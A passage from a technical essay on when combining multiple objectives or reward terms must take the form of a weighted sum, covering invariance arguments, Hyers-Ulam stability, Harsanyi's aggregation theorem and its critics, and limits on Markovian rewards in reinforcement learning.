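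d'Aspremont and Gevers (2001), in *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability*, whose earlier work supplies the method for that proof, note that the same framework can serve as multi-objective decision theory, with objectives in place of people. But they also describe a case where the argument from arbitrary zeros fails. If the only thing that matters is how much each person consumes of a single good, consumption has a natural zero and a meaningful unit, and one can argue that no other scale is appropriate. Kilos of mineral are like this, and so are collisions or correct answers.

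Mishra and Sen derive the condition from incentives instead. In their setting, a city planner chooses between an opera house, a school and a park after asking residents what each is worth to them. The planner can use payments to make honesty every resident's best strategy, whatever the others report. Suppose the planner's rule picks the park, and then every resident's value for the park rises by more than their value for either alternative. The rule must still pick the park if payments are to make honesty the best strategy. So the rule responds to differences in value between options. If it also treats the options alike, the ranking behind it satisfies all three conditions and must be based on a weighted sum. This is a good reason to use a weighted sum when the components are reports from self-interested people, but it doesn't apply to reward terms that a program computes.

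### Rescaling leads to logarithms

Suppose the components have arbitrary units instead of arbitrary zeros, so the ranking must stay the same when each positive component is multiplied by its own positive constant. Multiplying x by c adds log c to log x, so the previous result applies to the logarithms. A continuous, monotone ranking must therefore order options by a weighted sum of logs. A product of powers gives the same ranking, which agrees with the result that Marichal credits to Aczél and colleagues.

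*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) gives an example from game theory. The price of anarchy compares the outcome of selfish play with the best outcome the players could reach together. Rescaling one player's utility changes this measure when welfare is the sum of utilities, but not when it is their product, known as Nash welfare.

*SIMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the logarithm directly from Cauchy's equation. The paper is about multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks, each with a loss, an error score that training tries to reduce. Losses can differ by orders of magnitude just because of how programmers define them. The method applies the same increasing function ψ to each loss. Its objective then measures how much another setting of the model's parameters could improve all the tasks at once, judged by the task that improves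 least. This objective is zero exactly when no other setting improves every task.

They require that rescaling any task's loss change this objective by at most a constant. Consider a case where the same task always improves least, with a loss of x now and y under the alternative. The objective reduces to ψ(x) − ψ(y), so the requirement becomes

ψ(cx) − ψ(cy) = ψ(x) − ψ(y).

Setting y = 1 and defining f(t) = ψ(t) − ψ(1) gives f(cx) = f(c) + f(x), which is Cauchy's equation with a product on the left instead of a sum. Its increasing solutions are f(x) = a·ln x, where a > 0.

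The logarithm doesn't make this objective a sum of logs. The objective still depends on the worst-improving task, which is possible because it uses what other parameter settings could achieve as well as the current losses. An aggregate that uses only the current losses can't avoid being a sum of logs in this way.

In a toy problem with two tasks, Chen and colleagues rescaled the losses in seven ways, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. The final losses had a variance of 57.3 across the rescalings with an equal-weight sum, but only 0.02 with their method. The geometric mean of the losses, which ranks models the same way as an equal-weight sum of log losses, also had a variance of 0.02. This insensitivity to scale follows from the algebra, but whether it produces better models is less clear. On a benchmark of street scenes, average performance was 30.8% above the baseline with their method, 30.0%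 with the geometric mean and 19.6% with the equal-weight sum. However, a smoothed version of the worst weighted loss, which is not invariant to scale, reached 30.3%. On indoor scenes, replacing the logarithm in their objective with the untransformed loss lowered performance by 2.8%, while replacing it with an approximately logarithmic function lowered it by only 0.07%.

If a ranking must stay the same wherever each component's zero is set, it must come from a weighted sum. For it to also stay the same when each component's unit changes independently, a single component must have all the weight. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove a related impossibility result for people's utilities. If each person's utility has its own arbitrary zero and unit, no ranking can meet even a weak requirement of impartiality.

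So the form of the aggregate depends on which operation it has to respect. For a single increasing function f, there are four basic cases, where w is a positive constant:

| Requirement | Solution |
|---|---|
| f(s + t) = f(s) + f(t) | wt |
| f(st) = f(s) + f(t) | w·log t |
| f(s + t) = f(s)·f(t) | e^(wt) |
| f(st) = f(s)·f(t) | t^w |

Heitzig and Potham's power functions belong to the last row, because a common delay multiplies every capability by the same factor.

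### When additivity nearly holds

Real preferences are unlikely to be exactly additive. In 1940 Stanisław Ulam asked when a function that nearly satisfies an equation of this kind must be close to one that satisfies it exactly, and in 1941 Donald Hyers answered the question for Cauchy's equation. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hyers-Ulam-Rassias stability* states the theorem that if U(x + y) never differs from U(x) + U(y) by more than ε, then exactly one additive function stays within ε of U everywhere.

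Hyers constructed that function as the limit of U(x), U(2x)/2, U(4x)/4, and so on. Since U(2x) is within ε of 2U(x), the first step changes the value by at most ε/2. The next step changes it by at most ε/4, the one after by at most ε/8, and so on, so the limit is within ε of U(x). The limit is additive because each step also halves the bound on the error in additivity. If U is monotone, the limit is too, so the limit is a weighted sum. The bound ε doesn't grow with the number of components.

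Suppose the mine owner values a load at 1 point per kilo, plus a bonus that rises to 1 point over the first kilo and then stops. Scoring two loads separately can count the bonus twice, so the two scores add up to at most 1 point more than the score of the combined load. The theorem then gives a weighted sum within 1 point of the owner's true valuation, namely the number of kilos. In general, if this error is at most ε, choosing the best option by the weighted sum loses at most 2ε in true worth, which hardly matters for large loads.

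But a fixed limit on the error is a strong assumption. If the score is √x, two loads of 100 kilos score a total of 20 separately and 14.1 together. For two loads of 10,000 kilos, the scores are 200 and 141, so the error is ten times larger. Themistocles Rassias extended the theorem to errors that grow more slowly than the amounts, and *On Ulam's Type Stability of the Cauchy Additive Equation* (Brzdęk, 2014) gives the bound. If the error is at most c(|x|^p + |y|^p), with p at least 0 and below 1, some additive function lies within c|x|^p / (1 − 2^(p−1)) of the original function at every x.

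For √x, p is ½ and the smallest possible c is about 0.29, so the bound is √x itself. The additive function that doubling produces is zero, because √(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ tends to 0 as n grows. The theorem is true here but useless, because the weighted sum it gives has a weight of zero.

Brzdęk also notes that the result fails at p = 1, when the error can grow in proportion to the amounts. For example, x + 0.01·x·log₂(1 + x) departs from additivity by at most 1% of the amounts being combined, but its value per unit grows without limit, so no fixed weight stays close to it, even in percentage terms. The growth is slow, though, and at about a thousand units the value per unit is still only 10% above where it started.

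*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2025) applies this mathematics to choices. In one of its models, each option is a list of payments, such as £10 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, and the value of a list is the sure payment that would be equally good. The model also assumes continuity and monotonicity. If a halfway mix of two lists is always worth the average of their values, to within ε, then the values are within 2ε of a weighted sum of the payments. An experimenter could in principle measure ε by asking people which options they find equally good.

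If multiplying every payment by the same factor also leaves the ranking unchanged, the weighted sum is exact, because any gap between it and the true value would grow with the payments and exceed 2ε for a large enough factor. Such scaling doesn't change a ranking by the minimum, but the minimum isn't a weighted sum, so its errors must be unbounded. For example, (10, 0) and (0, 10) each have a minimum of 0 and their halfway mix has a minimum of 5, while for (1000, 0) and (0, 1000) the mix has a minimum of 500.

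### Are two batches worth the sum of their worths?

The proof from additivity is short because the premise already contains most of the conclusion. Adding an identical copy of a batch doubles every component, and additivity requires the total worth to double too, however large the batch is. Anyone who believes in diminishing returns will reject this, as will anyone who thinks half a proof is worth less than half as much as a whole one.

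Suppose an AI system finds papers for a scientist. She learns most of what she needs from the first few, and later ones increasingly repeat them, so x papers are worth 4√x points to her. The time to read each paper subtracts 1 point. The system should return four papers, which gives 8 − 4 = 4 points, while nine would give 12 − 9 = 3. A weighted sum of the number of papers and the reading time can't represent this. If its weight on papers is below 1, the system should return none, and if the weight is above 1, it should return every paper it can find.

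If outcomes were certain and there were no reading effort to trade off against the number of papers, diminishing returns would not be a problem for a weighted sum, because 4√x and x both rank more papers above fewer.

A designer could reply that the component should be the scientist's benefit, 4√x, not the number of papers. The total is then a weighted sum of benefit and time, but additivity no longer justifies the weighted sum, because benefits don't add when batches are combined. Four papers have a benefit of 8, but eight have a benefit of 11.3, not 16. The designer could instead score the second batch of four only for what it adds to the first, which is 3.3. Those scores do add up, but each batch's score depends on the earlier batches, so the reward is no longer Markov unless the state records what the scientist has already read.

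The premise is much more plausible when batches don't affect each other. Four papers for one scientist and four for another in a different field are worth 8 + 8. The premise also holds for minerals sold at a fixed price.

A weighted sum also holds approximately for small changes, but the weights then depend on the starting point. If an owner values x kilos of one mineral and y kilos of another at √x + √y and has (100, 25) in the warehouse, another kilo of the first adds about 0.05 and another kilo of the second about 0.1. Weights of 1 and 2 are therefore about right for small deliveries. With (25, 100), the right weights are 2 and 1, and a designer who keeps the old ones gets the relative value of the two minerals wrong by a factor of four.

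## Linearity from uncertainty: Harsanyi's theorem and its critics

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum from assumptions about choices between lotteries, without assuming anything about adding batches together. His components were the utilities of people in a society, and the aggregate was an impartial observer's judgement, but the theorem applies equally to the objectives of one AI system.

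### The premises

A ranking of lotteries has an expected-utility scale if it is complete, transitive, independent and continuous. Independence means that if lottery p is better than q, then a 30% chance of p, and otherwise r, is better than a 30% chance of q, and otherwise r. The same must hold for every other probability and every r. Continuity excludes outcomes so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of them outweighs everything else. Harsanyi's premises are:

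- each component is an expected-utility scale;
- the aggregate is an expected-utility scale;
- if two lotteries are equally good for every component, they are equally good for the aggregate.

It follows that the aggregate is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + c. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) restates the theorem for reinforcement learning, where the lotteries are the possible futures that a policy leads to. Pitis points out that the weights must be the same in every state and under every policy.

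The indifference premise follows from a more familiar kind of unanimity, by an argument given in the LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.) Suppose the aggregate prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, and that there is at least one pair of options, C and D, where everyone prefers C. Now suppose everyone finds A and B equally good, but the aggregate prefers B. If we mix a tiny chance of C into A and the same chance of D into B, everyone prefers the first mixture. But if the chance is small enough, continuity means that the aggregate still prefers the second, which contradicts unanimity.

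### The proof

Harsanyi's theorem has a short proof along the lines of d’Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*:

1. If two lotteries give every component the same average, they are equally good for every component, so they are equally good for the aggregate. The aggregate's value for a lottery therefore depends only on the list of averages. Call this value F(a), where a = (a₁, …, aₙ).
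2. Toss a coin between a lottery with averages a and one with averages b. The toss has averages (a + b)/2. Because the aggregate is an expected-utility scale, the toss is worth ½F(a) + ½F(b). So F((a + b)/2) = ½F(a) + ½F(b), and the same works for any other probability.
3. Set the zeros so that some possible outcome scores 0 on every component, and subtract a constant so that F(0) = 0. Mixing a with this outcome gives F(λa) = λF(a) for any probability λ. Then F(a + b) = 2F((a + b)/2) = F(a) + F(b), so F is additive and, with the constant restored, affine.

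This argument doesn't need monotonicity, because F(λa) = λF(a) holds for irrational probabilities as well as rational ones. The components can also have a maximum, because a lottery between two possible outcomes is always possible, even when adding their lists of scores would give an impossible one.

### What fixes the weights

The three premises allow zero and negative weights. Pitis keeps the weak indifference premise because it lets the aggregate go against a sociopath when everyone else is indifferent. Making every weight positive requires strong Pareto, the condition that the aggregate prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one component prefers it and none prefers the other.

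The weights may still not be unique. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) states the theorem with the exact condition for uniqueness, which is that no component's utility is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. Suppose a language model's reward has a score x for accuracy, a score y for clarity and a judge's overall score z that always equals x + y. Then x + y + z and 3x + 3y − z are the same function, so the function doesn't determine whether z's weight is positive. The weights are unique if, for each component, some pair of lotteries differs in value for that component alone.

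Even unique weights depend on the units used to measure each person's utility. Doubling the numbers on Ann's scale halves her weight without changing any ranking. D'Aspremont and Mongin obtain equal weights by adding anonymity, the condition that swapping two people's utilities makes no difference. That condition is meaningful only if someone has already decided how a unit of Ann's utility compares with a unit of Bob's.

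d’Aspremont and Mongin also connect Harsanyi's approach to the argument from arbitrary zeros. Mixing every list of utilities with a fixed list w, so that the original list has probability λ, multiplies it by λ and adds (1 − λ)w. That is a common change of unit together with a separate change of zero for each person. So a ranking of lists of utilities satisfies independence exactly when such changes never affect it.

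### Curved aggregates and straight ones

If the two numbers in the mine example are now values on the expected-utility scales of two clients, one for each mineral, then both clients are indifferent between a sure (5, 5) and a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), because each averages 5 either way. The aggregate should therefore score the two options equally. But √x + √y gives the sure option 4.47 and the toss 3.16. It even ranks a sure (4, 4), which scores 4, above the toss, although both clients prefer the toss.

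Taking the square roots of the average outcome instead satisfies the indifference premise, because it raises the value of the toss to 4.47 as well. But the aggregate is then no longer an expected utility, which would value a toss between two outcomes worth 3.16 each at 3.16. √x + √y therefore fails one premise or the other, depending on whether the square roots are taken before or after averaging, while a weighted sum satisfies both.

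This argument doesn't rule out √x + √y if x and y are kilos. Suppose each client finds a sure 2.5 kilos exactly as good as an even chance of 10 kilos or none. That is consistent with an expected-utility scale of √kilos, since √2.5 ≈ 1.58 is half of √10. Both clients then prefer the sure 5 kilos to the gamble, and √x + √y is a plain sum of their utilities.

Pitis uses the same point to reconcile Harsanyi's theorem with the separable aggregates that go back to Debreu. Machine-learning papers sometimes cite a theorem in this tradition that allows aggregates of the form m(x₁) + … + m(xₙ), where m can be a curved power function. Applying m to one component's scale doesn't change how that component ranks options, but it determines whether the scale is an expected-utility scale. If the components and the aggregate are all expected-utility scales, m must be a straight line.

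So a designer needs to know what scale each component is on before using Harsanyi's theorem to justify a weighted sum. Training usually maximises average total reward, which treats the total as an expected-utility scale. This doesn't show that a component, such as a comfort score between 0 and 1, is also an expected-utility scale. It doesn't show this for a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of definite answers either, because those people never chose between gambles.

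### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Harsanyi thought the theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen disagreed, writing in 1977 that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", only linearity. He argued that expected-utility numbers describe how people choose between gambles, and that the theorem doesn't show that they also measure how well people's lives go.

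For example, suppose Ann's welfare x and Bob's welfare y can each range from 0 to 10, but both are cautious and find a sure 2.5 as good as an even chance of 10 or 0. Their expected-utility scales are then the square roots of their welfare. Under Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights, the observer ranks outcomes by √x + √y, which puts (5, 5) above (10, 0). A classical utilitarian, who adds up welfare itself, ranks them equally.

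John Weymark added in 1991 that the linearity depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers to represent people's preferences. If each person's expected utility is u, we could equally well use v = u², which ranks every lottery the same way. The observer's sum u₁ + u₂ then becomes √v₁ + √v₂. Since both formulas give the same ranking, Weymark thought the linearity of the first had no ethical significance.

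Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by starting with the classical utilitarian. This observer ranks sure outcomes by total welfare, and each person's welfare agrees with that person's own ranking of sure outcomes. Now suppose that the observer can extend the ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking is a weighted sum of expected utilities. On sure outcomes it must also agree with total welfare. With two people whose welfare is s and t, this means

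f(s + t) = g(s) + h(t),

where f, g and h are increasing. This is Pexider's equation, so all three functions are straight lines with the same slope, provided that people's welfare levels vary continuously and independently enough. Each person's welfare scale is therefore an expected-utility scale after all. Any other observer who satisfies Harsanyi's premises must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare, though not necessarily with equal weights.

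The argument assumes that the utilitarian ranking can be extended in this way, but it can't be for Ann and Bob. If the utilitarian observer maximises average total welfare, a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) beats a sure (4, 4) by 10 to 8, although Ann and Bob both prefer the sure 4. Fleurbaey and Mongin know of no utilitarian who would reject the assumption, except by rejecting expected utility or the Pareto condition. But McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, point out that if Sen and Weymark are right, it isn't clear why a classical utilitarian should be committed to expected utility. The reply does establish that, on Sen's position, someone who adds up welfare and thinks people are cautious about their own welfare has to overrule some unanimous preferences or give up expected utility.

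### Fairness before and after chance

Under the indifference premise, only each person's own prospects matter, so the correlation between people's outcomes makes no difference. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, discuss an example from Roger Myerson. Under one policy, Ann and Bob both get 1 if a fair coin lands heads and both get 0 if it lands tails. Under another, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 0 on heads, while Ann gets 0 and Bob gets 1 on tails. Each person has an even chance of 1 or 0 under both policies, so the premise requires the observer to be indifferent. Someone who cares about equality after the coin lands would prefer the first policy.

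The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the other main premise, that the observer maximises expected utility, can conflict with giving people a fair chance. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine and two equally sick patients, Ann and Bob. Tossing a coin seems fairer than giving the dose to Ann. But if giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob, an observer who maximises expected utility must rank the toss as equally good.

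A commenter on the LessWrong post describes a similar bargaining problem. One agent wants at least 90% of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants the same for staples. Without an AI they would fight, and each would have a 30% chance of winning. An AI that makes neither worse off has to prefer a 50/50 lottery to either sure outcome, which no expected-utility maximiser does. Another commenter suggests tossing a coin once and then building an AI with whatever fixed goal the toss selects. That AI would maximise expected utility, but as the first commenter replies, it wouldn't embody the agents' joint preferences, because the agents have already chosen the lottery themselves.

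The LessWrong post defends Harsanyi by arguing that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, and their utilities already take that into account. Adding a separate term for equality can make everyone worse off. Suppose the observer adds up Ann's and Bob's utilities and subtracts a tenth of the gap between them. A policy that flips a fair coin to decide which of them gets 1 and which gets 0 scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A policy that gives both of them 1 with a probability of 46%, and otherwise gives both 0, scores 0.92. The observer picks the second policy, which lowers each person's chance of getting 1 from 50% to 46%.

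This argument is strong if the components are people who have a claim to get what they all prefer, but much weaker if they are reward terms. Suppose a language model's responses are scored 1 or 0 for correctness and 1 or 0 for safety. Under one policy, half the responses are both correct and safe and the other half are neither. Under another, half are correct but unsafe and half are safe but wrong. Both scores average ½ under each policy, so the indifference premise requires the designer to be indifferent between the two policies. But if a response is useful only when it is both correct and safe, the second policy is worthless. The designer can judge it worthless without overruling anyone's preferences, because correctness and safety don't have preferences.

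### When beliefs differ

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. This is usually harmless for several objectives in one training run, because their averages all come from the same simulated or real environment. It is a much bigger assumption when an AI acts for people who disagree about the facts.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from an equal split.

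A robot that always maximises the same weighted sum of their utilities can't carry out this agreement. With a weight of r for Alice and 1 − r for Bob, it gives Bob everything if r is below ⅓, splits the cake if r is between ⅓ and ⅔, and gives Alice everything if r is above ⅔. The colour can affect its choice only when r is exactly ⅓ or ⅔, where the robot could use it to break a tie. Even then, at least one person expects a utility of no more than 20.

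Critch proves that the robot must instead evaluate each person's prospects using that person's own beliefs, and multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 9 to 1. Alice's share of the weight is then 90%, which is above ⅔, so she gets the cake. If people have the same beliefs, these probabilities are equal and cancel out, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weights again.

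Before any evidence arrives, every Pareto-optimal policy still maximises some weighted sum of Alice's expected utility, calculated with her beliefs, and Bob's, calculated with his. This is because Critch's robot can choose between policies at random, which makes the set of achievable pairs of expected utilities convex. But there is no longer a single set of probabilities under which the robot can maximise one fixed sum of utilities as evidence comes in.

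One objection to honouring such bets is that they can leave both people worse off. If red and green are equally likely, Alice and Bob get an average of 15 each, less than they would get from sharing. They agree on the policy only because at least one of them is wrong. Pitis makes this criticism of a closely related scheme, which does worse for everyone when the AI is better informed than the people it serves. Pitis suggests working towards shared probabilities instead. But Critch assumes that Alice and Bob already know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so shared probabilities would have to be imposed on at least one of them, and the people negotiating over an AI may not accept that.

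### Weaker assumptions about risk

Several later theorems keep the spirit of Harsanyi's argument without assuming expected utility. Mongin and Pivato arrange outcomes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each possible state of the world, such as rain or sun. Nobody supplies any probabilities. The ranking of whole tables must be continuous, and raising any one number must improve the table. There are two further conditions:

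- if only one person's row changes, the whole table improves exactly when the row improves by that person's ranking of rows;
- if only one state's column changes, the whole table improves exactly when the column improves by the observer's ranking of columns, which is the same in every state.

Each row overlaps each column in one cell, so by Gorman's result on overlapping groups, these conditions make every group of cells preferentially independent of the rest. Debreu's theorem then gives a sum with one term per cell. Because the observer ranks columns in the same way in every state, the terms for rain must be a fixed multiple of the terms for sun. These multiples act as probabilities once they are scaled to add up to one. The ranking therefore follows the expected value of u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ), where each u can be curved.

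So everyone must maximise expected utility with the same probabilities, although the premises mention neither expected utility nor probabilities. Mongin and Pivato regard the result as ambivalent because it strengthens Harsanyi's case by starting from weaker assumptions, but also shows that the case fails outside expected utility theory. If people's probabilities differ, the result becomes an impossibility theorem, because no ranking can be consistent with both the people's judgements of their own prospects and the observer's judgement of each state.

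Gustafsson and colleagues use dominance conditions and take the probabilities as given. If one policy is at least as good as another in every state, society must rank it at least as high. Society must also prefer a policy that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Here "better" means only that the person is at least as likely to reach each level of utility and more likely to reach some. Even people who don't maximise expected utility would normally accept this.

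A short argument shows why these conditions lead to separability. Suppose that the choice between two situations u and v for Ann and Bob depended on Carol. When Carol has 1, u is at least as good as v, but when she has 9, v is better. Consider three policies whose outcome depends on a coin:

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| f | u, Carol has 1 | u, Carol has 9 |
| g | v, Carol has 1 | u, Carol has 9 |
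| h | u, Carol has 1 | v, Carol has 9 |

Policy f is at least as good as g, because they differ only on heads. Policy h is better than f, because they differ only on tails. So h is better than g. But g and h give each person the same chances. Ann and Bob each get their part of u or v with even odds, and Carol gets 1 or 9 with even odds. Society must therefore be indifferent between g and h, which contradicts h being better than g.

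With at least three people, continuity and one more technical condition, society must maximise the expected value of φ₁(x₁) + … + φₙ(xₙ). The technical condition is that, for any outcome, changing one person's level while everyone else is at zero can produce an outcome that is equally good for society. This fails when utilities have a maximum. The theorem does not require the φs to be linear. If they are all the same strictly concave function, society prefers a sure ½ for each of two people to 1 for one and 0 for the other. This agrees with Pitis's remark, since φ₁(x₁), …, φₙ(xₙ) now serve as the expected-utility scales.

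Gustafsson and colleagues also have a version for populations that can change, which drops the technical condition and applies dominance only to people certain to exist. This version rules out averaging. Suppose Bob exists for certain, while Ann exists only if a fair coin lands heads, in which case her utility is 1. Under one policy Bob has 1 on heads and 7 on tails, and under another he has 9 on heads and 1 on tails. The second policy is better for Bob in expectation and the same for Ann, but expected average utility is 4 under the first and 3 under the second. A reward that averages over whichever terms apply to a response has the same fault, because improving one term's scores can lower the expected reward.

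McCarthy and colleagues assume less about risk than either of these theorems. They start with a single ranking of the prospects a person might face, which can violate any or all of the expected-utility axioms. They then require that:

- only each person's own prospect matters;
- if everyone is certain to end up equally well off, society ranks lotteries as the individual ranking does;
- swapping people's positions in one branch of a lottery makes no difference.

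Under the last condition, society can replace any lottery with an even mixture of all the ways of shuffling people's positions in it. Everyone then faces the same prospect, an equal chance of each person's original prospect. Society must therefore judge a lottery as someone with an equal chance of being anyone in it would. For example, (10, 0) becomes an even chance of 10 or 0, and (4, 4) becomes a sure 4, so society prefers (4, 4) exactly when the individual ranking places the sure 4 higher.

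If the individual ranking maximises expected utility, this rule gives Harsanyi's sum. If the individual ranking depends only on the worst case, the social ranking depends only on the worst-off member, and no sum appears. But that social ranking violates strong Pareto, because it treats Bob having 1 and Bob having 2 as equally good whenever Ann has 0. McCarthy and colleagues generalise this by showing that, under their three conditions, a natural extension of strong Pareto is essentially equivalent to independence. Requiring the social ranking to respect stochastic dominance also restores the expected sum, under some common background assumptions.

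Giving up expected utility in this way doesn't accommodate the fairness objections. Someone who could be either person has an even chance of 1 or 0 under both of Myerson's policies, and under both ways of allocating the medicine, so society must still be indifferent between the two options in each case. The approach also needs a common scale for everyone's situation from the start. That may be reasonable for people, but a designer would first have to decide what level of safety is as good as a given level of comfort.

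### How alignment writers use the theorem

The LessWrong post applies the theorem to a "Friendly AI" that serves all of humanity, and concludes that the AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities or risk choosing something that everyone thinks is worse. Commenters objected that this oversells the result, since anyone who dislikes the conclusion can reject a premise. One pointed out that the argument also assumes a fixed set of people with fixed preferences. Without that premise, the AI might raise its total by creating, removing or altering people, and the post was edited to say so. Others noted that real people don't satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Someone replied that the AI would first work out what people would prefer if they were rational, but this leaves much of the difficulty to be resolved before the theorem applies.

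The post also discusses "utility monsters", beings who gain so much more from resources than anyone else that maximizing total utility would give them everything. Its author replies that a small weight on the monster's utility solves the problem. The theorem allows this but doesn't specify how small the weight should be.

Pitis uses the theorem as one step in a proof that objectives with different discount factors can't in general be combined into a single Markov reward. One of Pitis's examples is a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob, who may not be equally patient.

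Critch considers two countries that could build a powerful AI together instead of racing each other. Harsanyi's theorem suggests that they could just negotiate over the weights. But in the cake example, every choice of fixed weights leaves at least one person expecting less than the bet on the colour would give them. Even with weights that shift, a policy that serves one country and ignores the other is on the Pareto front. Critch therefore lists further problems to solve before such a deal is realistic, including what each side could get without an agreement and whether each has an incentive to report its beliefs and goals honestly.

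## Linearity from time: what a single reward per step can express

Most reinforcement learning algorithms take one reward per step and maximise the discounted total. As the mining example showed, a curved aggregate can favour one policy when applied to each step's rewards and another when applied to the whole return. A designer who cares about the whole return therefore can't always apply the aggregate at each step instead.

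### Each step or the whole return

Take an episode with two steps, where r₀ and r₁ are the lists of rewards at each step. Applying an aggregate u to the return gives u(r₀ + γr₁), and applying it at each step gives u(r₀) + γu(r₁). Suppose these must be equal whatever the rewards are:

u(r₀ + γr₁) = u(r₀) + γu(r₁)

1. If both lists are zero, then u(0) = u(0) + γu(0), so u(0) = 0.
2. If only r₀ is zero, then u(γr₁) = γu(r₁).
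3. Putting this back into the equation gives u(r₀ + γr₁) = u(r₀) + u(γr₁). If rewards can be any size, γr₁ can be any list, so u is additive.

An additive, monotone aggregate is a weighted sum, and a weighted sum satisfies the equation for episodes of any length. A square root does not satisfy it for two rewards of 1 with no discounting, because taking the square root at each step and adding the results gives 1 + 1 = 2, while taking the square root of the return gives √2 ≈ 1.41.

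The problem disappears if all the rewards arrive at the last step, because there are no rewards from different steps to add up. For example, a designer who scores only a language model's complete answer can use any nonlinear function of accuracy and length as the reward.

Other tasks need a nonlinear function both at each step and on the total. Mertens and colleagues describe three workers who share three tasks with toxic substances. A worker's average daily dose is the task's toxicity × (1 − the worker's skill), and harm rises steeply at about 25 units in a day or 400 in a month. If the most skilled worker always does the most toxic task, the daily dose is a safe 17.5 units, but the monthly total is 525. Rotating the workers spreads the monthly dose among them, but the least skilled worker then gets 56 units on some days. Mertens and colleagues trained one agent on daily harm, which avoided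 switching tasks, and another on monthly harm, which rotated the workers and sometimes exceeded the daily limit.

### Could a different reward per step do the job?

Applying the square root at each step gives the wrong total, and for a single component, no other reward per step gives the right one. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if two Markov rewards put all possible histories in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, then one return is an affine function of the other. This also rules out a Markov reward whose return equals the logarithm or any other standard risk-averse function of the original return.

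For example, suppose γ is 0.5, the episode goes on forever, and the agent can earn 0, ½ or 1 at each step. Earning ½ at every step gives a return of 1, and so does earning 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. A new reward f that keeps the same order must keep this tie, so 2f(½) = f(1) + f(0). This puts f(½) exactly halfway between f(0) and f(1), so the three points lie on a straight line. When γ is at least 0.5, there are enough ties of this kind to force every such f to be a straight line.

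Skalse and Abate were not sure the theorem needed a lower limit on γ, but it does fail when γ is small. With γ = 0.1, the first step where two histories differ outweighs all later steps, so changing the middle reward from 0.5 to 0.6 doesn't change how the histories are ranked, even though the new return is not an affine function of the old one. This hardly matters in practice, where γ is usually 0.9 or more.

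A more important exception is an environment in which no state can be reached in more than one way, so each state reveals everything that came before it. A designer could then choose the rewards to produce any curve. But this would require detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same reward would produce different behaviour in a different environment.

### Skalse and Abate's theorem for several rewards

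With k reward components, each policy has a list of expected returns, J₁ to Jₖ. Suppose a rule ranks all policies using only these lists. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markov reward gives the same ranking, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. The weights can be zero or negative, because the theorem doesn't assume that higher returns improve a policy's rank.

In a mine that never closes, a company digs one kilo a day of either of two minerals, with γ = 0.9. A reward of 1 every day adds up to a return of 10, so if the company digs for the first mineral with probability p each day and for the second otherwise, the expected returns are J₁ = 10p and J₂ = 10(1 − p). If a Markov reward gives a points for a day on the first mineral and b points for a day on the second, its expected return is 10(pa + (1 − p)b). This is a straight line in p, so it is highest when p is 0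 or 1, unless it is the same everywhere. But √J₁ + √J₂ is 3.16 at both ends and 4.47 at p = 1/2, so no Markov reward can rank the policies the same way.

The general proof uses the same idea:

1. For each state and action, calculate how often the policy takes that action in that state, counting later occasions for less. The expected return of any Markov reward is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so it is linear in the frequencies.
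2. If two policies have the same J₁, …, Jₖ, the rule ranks them equally. The single reward must therefore give them the same expected return.
3. So the single reward's expected return can't change when the frequencies change in a way that leaves J₁, …, Jₖ the same. By linear algebra, it must be a weighted sum of J₁, …, Jₖ, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

The last step needs policies whose frequencies can vary a little in every relevant direction. Policies that choose actions at random provide them.

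This resembles Harsanyi's theorem, with histories as the outcomes and returns as people's utilities. But Harsanyi's premises cover every lottery over a finite set of outcomes. An agent can have infinitely many possible histories, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them. Skalse and Abate point out that the theorem can fail under these conditions, so they needed a separate proof.

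### Four rules that a Markov reward can't reproduce

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four common rules for combining objectives. For each rule, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only in special cases.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a Markov reward can match it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | by J₁, with later objectives only breaking ties | any two rewards that distinguish between policies rank them identically or in reverse |
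| Worst case | by the lowest of J₁, …, Jₖ | one reward's expected return is never above any other's |
| Thresholds met | by how many of J₁, …, Jₖ reach their targets | every policy meets the same targets |
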